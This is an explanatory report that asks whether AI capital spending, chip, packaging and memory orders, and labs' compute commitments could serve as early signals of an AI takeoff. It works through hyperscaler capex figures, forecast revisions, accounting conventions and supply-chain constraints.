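# AI Capital Spending and Compute Demand as Advance Signals of an AI Takeoff

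## What would an AI takeoff be, and why look for it in spending?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human-level usefulness to far greater capability, with large effects on the economy. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen and how fast it would go. Part of the evidence, though, is physical. AI models run on costly equipment, and the companies behind them order chips, put up buildings and sign contracts for electricity well before the resulting models exist. Those with shares on the stock market also have to report much of this to investors. Some observers therefore read capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment, as an early sign of a takeoff. The sums invite that reading. As a share of US GDP, frontier AI companies are deploying more capital than the Manhattan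 Project and the Apollo program combined, write Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

"Takeoff" refers to an outcome, and an intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could produce it. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research again. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. In more recent versions of the argument, an AI that is only good at AI research could start the loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion and calls any threshold "fairly arbitrary".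 Chan and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which advances that would otherwise take years must arrive in months or less.

People often use the terms for an AI takeoff interchangeably. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for one event, machines overtaking human intelligence. Economic evidence calls for a distinction between very capable AI and a transformed economy, because the two need not arrive together. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues allow for a slower outcome even with superhuman systems, since experiments take time to run, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulation.

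### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, better data and better ways to refine a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining the materials, building the factories and running them.

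They expect automation to reach software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies own both the workflows and the data needed to automate it. Chip design depends more on physical experiments and on specialists outside the AI companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which is advancing more slowly. The loops also differ in how long they take to go around once, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Software has the shortest generation time because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while chip production has to wait for new factories.

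Because each loop would probably still be running when the next one started, Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of explosion. A software-driven intelligence explosion relies on better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs more chip production as well. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict, they put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added and 90 percent for the full stack. They also estimate that, before reaching physical limits, software could increase effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) by about 13 factors of ten, chip technology by 6 and chip production on Earth by 5. These are rough estimates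 from early 2025, but if they are anywhere near right, software could improve the most while requiring the fewest purchases.

A chip production loop would be easy to see in purchases, because it would involve mines, factories and power plants. A software loop would be harder to see, since it could begin inside one company on machines it already owned. Past spending would still matter, because it determines how many machines there are. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to a single leading developer could already sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs.

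To detect the start of an explosion, Chan and colleagues would look at the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and at the pace of improvement in algorithms. These measures are better evidence than spending, but companies hold most of the data. Outsiders can see spending, while what companies voluntarily publish about the other measures is incomplete and uneven.

### From a budget to a model

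The easiest way to see how money is linked to capability is to follow a single accelerator, a chip that does the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs).

AI capital spending begins with a forecast. Planners at hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run cloud data centers at very large scale, estimate how much computing their customers and their own researchers will want. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, make the same kind of estimate. Each company then sets a budget, and its executives give investors a spending figure for the coming year, known as guidance.

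The company then orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia. The order joins a backlog of orders that have been signed but not yet delivered. Nvidia designs its processors but has other companies make them, mostly TSMC in Taiwan, which prints many copies of a processor onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The processor needs fast memory close by, which memory companies supply as stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A further step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor into one accelerator. TSMC's main process for this step is called CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging capacity is enough to delay the finished accelerator.

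Meanwhile the buyer secures a site, contracts for electricity and often waits in an interconnection queue, the list of projects seeking permission to connect to the grid. Builders put up the data center while the chips are still in production, and if the power comes late, the chips sit idle. Once the data center and chips are ready, engineers wire the accelerator to thousands of others and start a training run. The developer refines and tests the resulting model, then releases it or keeps it for internal use. The order of these steps is fairly fixed, but how long they take and how reliably more computing power yields a better model are separate questions.

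One accelerator can therefore appear in several statistics, first in the buyer's guidance, then in Nvidia's backlog, then in TSMC's sales and finally in the buyer's reported capex. All four series may rise because of the same chips, so an analyst who treats them as independent confirmations of a boom may be counting one decision four times.

A company may also buy a chip for training and end up using it for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. An order shows that somebody wanted computing power, but not whether they wanted it for a research program that might set off an explosion or for a customer service chatbot.

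### What makes an indicator lead

Economists classify indicators by whether they turn before, with or after the thing they track. The Conference Board (2026), a US research organization, publishes the best-known set. Its leading index has ten components, including new orders for capital goods, building permits, share prices and consumer expectations, and tends to turn about seven months before the business cycle does. The coincident index combines employment, personal income, sales and industrial production, and moves with the economy. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn afterwards and help confirm what has happened.

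The leading components are mostly plans, promises and opinions, so they move early but can be wrong. The Conference Board's leading index fell by 2.6 percent between January and July 2025 and by a further 1.3 percent in the six months to January 2026, while the coincident index rose by 0.3 percent in each period.

Economists can check how well an indicator has predicted recessions because there have been many of them. There has never been an AI takeoff, so nobody can calculate how many months capital spending leads one by, or how often it gives a false alarm. Analysts can establish only that chip orders lead chip deliveries, and that deliveries lead the computing power available for training. Whether that computing power leads a takeoff is disputed.

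One way around the problem is to wait for the economy itself to change. The Takeoff Tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does this. It defines takeoff as explosive economic growth and deliberately leaves out "more leading, speculative indicators". It compares recent values of 12 series, including output, productivity and energy use, with the range expected from their pre-2020 history. In mid-2026 it rated seven series as neutral, three as mild evidence of takeoff and two as strong evidence, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". The two strong ratings were for capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets, both of which had been rising for years. Information-processing equipment, the series closest to AI spending, was rated as mild evidence. Its share of all business equipment had recovered to a level last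 reached in the early 2000s, but that earlier peak came with the internet and telecom boom, which did not lead to a takeoff.

The tracker is less likely to mislead than a count of chip orders, but it would confirm a takeoff only after the effects had reached the national accounts. Earlier warning requires evidence that depends more on people's beliefs.

### Expectations, commitments and usage

The indicators differ in what moves them. Expectation-driven indicators, such as company guidance and share prices, move with what buyers and investors believe about the future, and can easily change in an afternoon. Others record commitments, such as chip orders and power contracts. These also depend on beliefs about the future, but the buyer has signed a contract, and backing out is usually expensive. Usage-driven indicators move with what people and programs consume now. The main ones are revenue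 from AI products and counts of tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) in which AI use is measured and billed.

| Indicator | Group | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | Expectation | What executives plan to spend |
| Share prices | Expectation | What investors think future profits are worth |
| Chip orders and backlogs | Commitment | Hardware that buyers have contracted to take |
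| Power contracts | Commitment | Electricity that buyers have reserved for later |
| Reported capex, and AI investment within GDP | Commitment, carried out | Equipment and buildings paid for or put in place |
| Token counts | Usage | How much text models process |
| AI revenue | Usage | What customers pay for AI |
| GPU rental prices | All three | What an hour of computing costs to hire |

GPU rental prices fit in more than one group because they reflect several kinds of decision. If people use AI more today, operators need more GPUs and the hourly price rises. It also rises if customers who expect a shortage next year rush to reserve capacity now. And it depends on orders and building projects begun long before, which determine how many GPUs are available to rent this month. A jump in the price could therefore come from heavier use, fear of a shortage, or a construction delay such as a late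 substation.

In November 2026 technology share prices fell sharply while Nvidia's revenue kept growing. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in a day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes this to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction, along with worries about financing, building delays and the returns on AI spending. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that shares in makers of chips and networking gear fell hard two days after voters rejected data centers in local ballots. Two weeks later the Nasdaq dropped 10 percent in a week, even though Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year before. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026)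 points to high interest rates, the test of valuations that came with Anthropic's stock-market debut, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. None of these explanations involves a setback in AI capability, though an observer who judged capability by share prices would have concluded that there had been a serious one.

Nvidia's revenue shows that data-center companies followed through on their orders and took delivery of the chips. It doesn't measure usage either, so checking whether there was enough work for those chips requires token counts and AI revenue.

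### The same spending, different reasons

Even the firmest commitment shows only what the buyer believed when signing, and buyers with quite different beliefs can place orders that look alike in Nvidia's accounts. This is the central difficulty with using spending to detect a takeoff. A developer that expects AI to automate its own research within a few years will want as many accelerators as it can get. A cloud company that doesn't expect this will also want them if its customers are waiting for capacity. A third company may doubt both the takeoff and the demand, but buy anyway because it fears being left behind if its rivals turn out to be right.

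Rising capex is weaker evidence of a takeoff if ordinary demand and rivalry could also explain it. Suppose an observer gives a takeoff in the coming years a 20 percent chance, and then capex doubles. If a doubling were 90 percent likely with a takeoff approaching and only 10 percent likely otherwise, the observer should raise that estimate to about 69 percent. But if ordinary demand and rivalry made a doubling 60 percent likely even with no takeoff in prospect, the estimate should rise only to about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general the strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the spending would be without a takeoff, which can't be determined from the amount spent alone.

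Ordinary demand is hard to measure. Croucher describes companies buying chips and securing power "often before the demand for them is clear", and notes that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-center loans. When a supplier helps pay for its own sales, orders can grow faster than the need for computing. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

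It is still reasonable to take the buyers' beliefs seriously, because they stand to lose a lot of money if they are wrong. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns make any overestimate extremely costly. A company that commits that much money gives stronger evidence of its beliefs than one that only predicts a takeoff in an interview. Some buyers also know more than the public, since AI developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them. An unusually large order from a developer could therefore reflect results the public hasn't seen. The same order from a company that rents out computing power is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because that company sees mainly its customers'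 requests.

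## How much is being spent on AI compute, and what do the figures count?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI computing power, or compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their quarterly reports, puts their combined capital spending (capex) between July and September 2026 at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, and now expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026.

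| Company | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $36bn | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | about $24bn | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $34.9bn | $45.2bn | over $140bn | $170bn |
| Meta | about $19bn | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | about $114bn | $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

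The 2025 figures marked "about" follow from the reported growth rates, and the January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, tracks a wider group that includes Oracle and China's largest cloud companies. In October 2025, its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) put the 2025 spending of eight cloud service providers (CSPs) at over $420 billion. That was 61 percent more than in 2024 and about as much as in 2023 and 2024 combined, which implies roughly $160 billion in 2023 and $260 billion in 2024. The growth rate in TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) implies a slightly higher 2025 total of about $440 billion. The firm has since added a ninth company, TikTok's creator ByteDance. In October 2026, it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent,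 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

The companies have been vaguer about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the big four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion, and The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported in July that Wall Street forecasts were similar.

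### How good have the forecasts been?

Companies have forecast the direction of their spending better than the amount. For July to September 2025, Microsoft forecast $30 billion and spent $34.9 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), so its forecast was 14 percent below actual spending. For the same months of 2026, it forecast more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*), so its forecast was at least 10 percent above actual spending.

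The second miss doesn't seem to reflect weaker demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed it on other companies delivering capacity late and said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Capex can therefore fall short because a company couldn't get all the equipment it wanted.

Annual guidance for 2026 has mostly gone up. For example, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta raised its range in April to $125 billion to $145 billion. Meta has since raised the bottom of that range twice more. The big four's combined guidance is now about 14 percent above the January figure. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last three months of the year to meet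 it. That is roughly what they spent in the previous three months, so they can reach the 2026 total without much further growth.

Outside analysts did worse. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 five times in a year:

| Date of forecast | Spending in 2026 | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over $520bn | 8 |
| November 2025 | over $600bn | 8 |
| February 2026 | over $710bn | 8 |
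| May 2026 | $830bn | 9 |
| August 2026 | $887bn | 9 |
| October 2026 | $957bn | 9 |

Adding ByteDance explains little of this increase. Judging by the published growth rates, it added only about $23 billion to the 2025 total, while the 2026 forecast rose by more than $430 billion. The forecast rose mainly because TrendForce follows the companies' own plans. Its *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) both came out after the companies had updated those plans. A higher TrendForce forecast therefore mostly repeats what the companies have already reported.

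TrendForce has also raised its forecast for 2027, from about $1.3 trillion in August to over $1.5 trillion two months later. Forecasters who keep guessing too low during a boom will look too cautious until spending falls, and this record doesn't show whether they would predict the fall.

### What counts as capex

These totals cover whole companies, and none of them separates AI spending from the rest. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about two thirds, but Amazon also spends on warehouses and a delivery network. Even within a cloud division, some servers run ordinary websites and databases.

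Some of the money goes to land and buildings. Google spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and the other 35 percent on data centers. It expects servers to last six years and data centers between seven and 40, so a building can hold several generations of chips. Construction spending adds no compute until the chips arrive, but it makes later chip purchases possible.

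Capex figures also depend on how companies classify their leases. A finance lease resembles buying something with a loan, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex and leaves operating leases out. Accountants usually treat a lease that covers most of an asset's life as a finance lease, so the classification depends on the asset's expected life. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would assume a life of 25 years for its data centers, up from 15. A 15-year lease that once covered a building's whole expected life would now cover only 60 percent of it. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases. For this reason alone, the company cut its 2026 capex guidance from $190 billion to about $175 billion, without changing its investment plans. It later cut the guidance to $170 billion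 because equipment would arrive late.

The other companies define capital spending in their own ways. Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald adds finance leases to Amazon's quarterly figure. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that the data company FactSet included finance leases and customer prepayments in its estimate of nearly $800 billion for the hyperscalers in 2026. These accounting choices may explain a difference of $60 billion or more between two estimates.

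Mixing conventions can distort growth rates too. In May, TrendForce wrote that Microsoft's $190 billion plan implied growth of about 130 percent, which would put its 2025 spending at about $83 billion. But Microsoft reported $34.9 billion for July to September 2025 alone. If both figures used the same measure, the other three quarters would have averaged only $16 billion. TrendForce probably compared a plan that included finance leases with a 2025 figure that left them out. If its October forecast of 106 percent growth has the same flaw, it is too high. Fitzgerald's calculation of 84 percent growth for the big four in the third quarter is probably a better guide.

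Some AI data centers hardly appear in the capex of the company that will use them. Meta is a 20 percent partner in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners put up the rest of the money, and Meta will start paying to lease the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Capex also excludes commitments to buy things in later years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex guidance for 2026. They extend over many years and cover energy and inventory as well as technical infrastructure, so they don't translate directly into future capex.

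The totals also depend on which companies are counted. According to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), five North American hyperscalers make up nearly 90 percent of TrendForce's August total, and the four Chinese companies make up the rest. TrendForce's list leaves out neoclouds and SpaceX, which now rents out GPUs on a large scale. Fiscal quarters can also differ from calendar quarters. Microsoft's fiscal year begins in July, so the $45.2 billion it reported for the "first quarter" of fiscal 2027 is what it spent between July and September 2026.

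### How the AI labs pay for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their capex barely reflects how much they use. Anthropic's capex was $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO prospectus (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

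Anthropic has promised to spend far more. In a November amendment to the prospectus, it listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The more useful figure for the next year is the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, which is about three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the second quarter. The comparison isn't exact, since the obligations include equipment as well as rent, but it suggests that Anthropic has committed to a large increase.

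Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. Using the October version of the prospectus, Forlini arrived at between $542 billion and $567 billion and Tully at $630 billion, apparently because they added up different sets of contracts. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70 percent of his total. Anthropic owes minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. However, it pays only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

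Anthropic may expect much more growth than these contracts suggest. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company planned its compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that it could meet its obligations if demand fell short. But he said this before Anthropic signed its deals with SpaceX, and the company may have become less cautious since.

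OpenAI's commitments appear in its suppliers' accounts. Microsoft's backlog of contracted revenue grew by 84 percent in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25 percent excluding OpenAI. These growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least about $215 billion of the backlog, not counting its commitments to other suppliers.

Adding any of these sums to the hyperscalers' capex would count some hardware twice. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of servers and rents them to a lab for $3 billion a year over five years. The cloud company reports $10 billion of capex and a $15 billion backlog, and the lab reports a $15 billion commitment. Adding the capex to the commitment gives $25 billion, but only $10 billion of hardware exists. The other $5 billion of rent covers the building, electricity, staff and profit. The $276 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft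 will help pay for equipment that already appears, or will later appear, in those companies' capex.

TrendForce's total covers nine companies, and SpaceX isn't one of them. The total therefore leaves out the GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX under deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Correcting the total would mean adding what SpaceX spent on the hardware rather than Anthropic's rent.

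Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease data centers from partners and in some cases buy the chips itself. Tully puts chips and related equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost, so Anthropic's capex could jump from almost nothing to many billions of dollars. Some of that increase would be new demand for compute, and some would be a switch from renting to owning.

### Turning dollars into compute

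Computing power doesn't rise in proportion to spending, because prices and technology both change. Gerut reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan for 2026 to higher component prices. The same purchases would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so prices across the whole plan rose by about 15 percent. Component prices must have risen more steeply. Around two thirds of the plan was for GPUs and general-purpose processors (CPUs), and if the whole $25 billion fell on that part, its prices rose by about 25 percent. Memory was a large part of the problem. Gartner (2026) forecast that prices for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, would rise by 125 percent in 2026.

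Working in the other direction, new chips usually do more calculations per dollar than old ones. To estimate how much more compute a company bought than in the previous year, an analyst can express each change as a ratio and combine them:

growth in compute = growth in spending ÷ growth in component prices × growth in performance per constant dollar

"Constant dollar" means that the last ratio holds component prices at the previous year's level. In an invented case, spending rises by 60 percent, component prices by 15 percent and performance per constant dollar by 30 percent. Dividing 1.60 by 1.15 gives 1.39, and multiplying that by 1.30 gives 1.81, so the company bought about 81 percent more compute. Ignoring the price rise would give an estimate of 108 percent, and ignoring the better chips would give 39 percent. If a published figure for performance per dollar already uses current prices,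 the analyst should skip the division to avoid counting the price rise twice.

TrendForce's revisions show how much prices can affect spending figures. Between August and October 2026, it raised its forecast for 2026 capex by about 8 percent, or $70 billion. It raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments only from 31 percent to 32.2 percent, which is about 1 percent more machines. TrendForce linked its higher spending forecast to more expensive server systems, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers. Most of the extra money therefore probably won't buy additional servers in 2026, although some of it may buy better ones.

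The firm expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90 percent in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to rise by only about 36 percent. The average server would then cost roughly 41 percent more, partly because of more expensive memory and partly because the new systems are more powerful. Compute per dollar will improve only if the average server's performance rises faster than its price, and the revenue and shipment forecasts don't show whether it will.

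The mix of assets a company buys can matter as much as prices. Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was only 30 percent higher than a year earlier, but the share spent on short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from about half to about 75 percent, as the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Spending on those assets therefore rose by more than 90 percent, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Higher prices account for some of this increase, but the amount of compute Microsoft bought almost certainly grew much faster than its capex.

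Purchases can also grow at a different rate from the stock of machines in use. In the invented case, suppose the company bought 100 units of compute last year and ended the year with 300. If it buys 181 this year and retires nothing, its purchases grow by 81 percent but its stock grows by only about 60 percent. A lab planning a training run depends on the part of that stock the cloud company hasn't already promised to other customers.

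The same stock can also do more work over time. Microsoft says it has quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of 2026 by using its chips, systems and software more efficiently.

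## What do orders for chips, packaging and memory say about the next few years?

Companies can't install more accelerators than the supply chain can make, however much they want to spend, and the supply chain takes years to expand. Order books, unlike capex guidance, therefore help to show how much hardware companies could get if money weren't a limit. But buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, so a long order book can exaggerate demand.

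### From lithography to finished servers

The chip supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines, and for an older type that also prints advanced chips, by 30 percent in 2027. It was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to 69 percent above the 2026 level. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company now wants to expand further because its planned supply won't fully meet demand in either year. TradingView's *Key facts*, an AI-generated summary of Reuters reporting, puts the plan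 at about 110 EUV machines a year by 2028, with perhaps 12 more.

Niederste-Berg reports in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* that ASML has no EUV capacity left to sell before 2029. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, but according to TradingView's summary, ASML has paused new orders for those years while it reassesses its capacity and its customers' readiness.

A year earlier, ASML's orders gave little sign of this surge. In the third quarter of 2025 it took €5.4 billion of new orders, less than its €7.5 billion of sales. ASML (2025) said only that it didn't expect 2026 sales to be lower than 2025 sales. It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, more than a third above the 2025 total. Even at the start of the supply chain, where companies must plan furthest ahead, orders gave less than a year's warning of the surge.

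Chipmakers such as TSMC use these machines to make wafers. An advanced wafer spends roughly three to four months in the factory, but TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. The company's spending in 2026 would therefore add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Most of the benefit would come in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC can make more AI chips on its existing lines by making fewer chips for phones and other products.

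Advanced packaging is quicker to expand than wafer production, and companies other than TSMC can do some of the work. Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that it had added suppliers of advanced packaging and of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit, according to 财联社. A packaging shortage in early 2027 could therefore ease within a year or so, while a wafer shortage could last longer. TSMC doesn't regularly publish the capacity of its CoWoS packaging lines, so most of the available figures are analysts' estimates.

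High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and takes more than two quarters to make. In October 2025, SK Hynix said customers had claimed all the memory it would produce in 2026. By December, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM. Micron expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open a production line in South Korea in 2028. Because HBM takes so long to make, memory from the Idaho factory would be unlikely to reach finished accelerators before 2028.

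The last step, assembling and installing servers, is comparatively fast. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one rack. Hyperscalers got it running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). But manufacturers need every part to finish an accelerator. If there are enough processors for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 9 million and memory for 8 million, they can finish only 8 million. Ordering more processors would then lengthen TSMC's order book without adding any compute.

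### Why Nvidia's commitments run ahead of its revenue

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It records revenue when it delivers products, most of which customers ordered months earlier. Its supply commitments are forward-looking because they cover components and factory capacity for products it has yet to sell.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Supply commitments at quarter end | Commitments ÷ revenue |
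|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $50.3bn | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $95.2bn | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $119bn | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $279bn | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | $390bn | 3.4 |

Over the year, revenue doubled while commitments grew almost eightfold. Fortune (2026) reported the first two commitment figures, and 财联社 reported the last in its account of the November call.

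Much of the eightfold increase came from longer contracts, so demand for accelerators grew by less than that. In February, Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* described supplies to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". By August, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* referred to "the next several years", and attributed the jump in commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion mainly to memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, traces the jump to long-term contracts with the three big memory makers. If a company replaces a one-year contract with a three-year one, its commitments triple even if it buys the same amount each month. Higher memory prices also raise the total.

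Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January. In August, it broke down the $279 billion of commitments it had in late July by the year they fall due:

| Period | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|
| August 2026 – January 2027 | $92bn |
| February 2027 – January 2028 | $87bn |
| February 2028 – January 2029 | $88bn |
| After January 2029 | $12bn |

Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. As of July, though, only about 4 percent of the money was due after January 2029.

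Nvidia's supply commitments and inventory would cover a little over three quarters of the cost of producing what it expects to sell between August 2026 and January 2028. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, which would bring fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion, and growth of about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion. At its forecast profit margins, everything it sells over those 18 months would cost about $270 billion to produce. In July it had $179 billion of supply commitments due in that period and $31.6 billion of inventory, or $211 billion in total.

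The commitments show that Nvidia was preparing for very large growth at least 18 months ahead. There is still little evidence that they predict revenue. They nearly doubled in the quarter to January 2026, and revenue rose by 70 percent over the next three quarters, but revenue had already been growing quickly. Some of the commitments may also be flexible. Nvidia has said in its annual reports that certain supply agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust purchases before it places firm orders.

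### Google's TPU and other custom chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI accelerators, so orders for Nvidia's chips don't cover the whole market. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's line is called Trainium. In December 2025, Broadcom reported a $73 billion backlog of AI products for delivery over the next 18 months. It also disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems.

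Most custom accelerators use TSMC's wafers and packaging, and HBM from the same three suppliers. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would account for about 60 percent of demand for CoWoS packaging in 2026, with Broadcom and AMD taking most of the rest. If Google bought fewer GPUs and made more TPUs, Nvidia's sales would fall, but total orders for memory and wafers might barely change. Orders further up the supply chain are therefore a better guide to the whole AI market than Nvidia's sales, although they also include chips for phones and PCs.

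Nvidia's share of revenue probably overstates its share of computing power. Its gross margin is about 75 percent, so a system that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A company that designs its own chip still pays its design partner, but it avoids much of that margin and can get more silicon for the same money. A shift toward custom chips could increase the supply of compute while Nvidia's revenue slowed.

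### How the memory shortage raised prices

The memory shortage arose partly because HBM competes for wafers with the standard DRAM used in PCs, phones and servers. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as DRAM to provide the same amount of storage. If a memory maker moves 20 of its 100 wafers from DRAM to HBM, its DRAM output falls by 20 percent, and the HBM provides only as much storage as about seven DRAM wafers would have. The company's total memory output therefore falls by about 13 percent, even with its factories running at full capacity.

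AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, so demand for it was rising just as manufacturers were moving wafers to HBM. New factories take years to build, and phones and PCs can't work without memory, so buyers bid against each other for the available supply. This helps explain why Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would more than double in 2026. Nvidia says higher memory and system prices have held back sales of consumer PCs.

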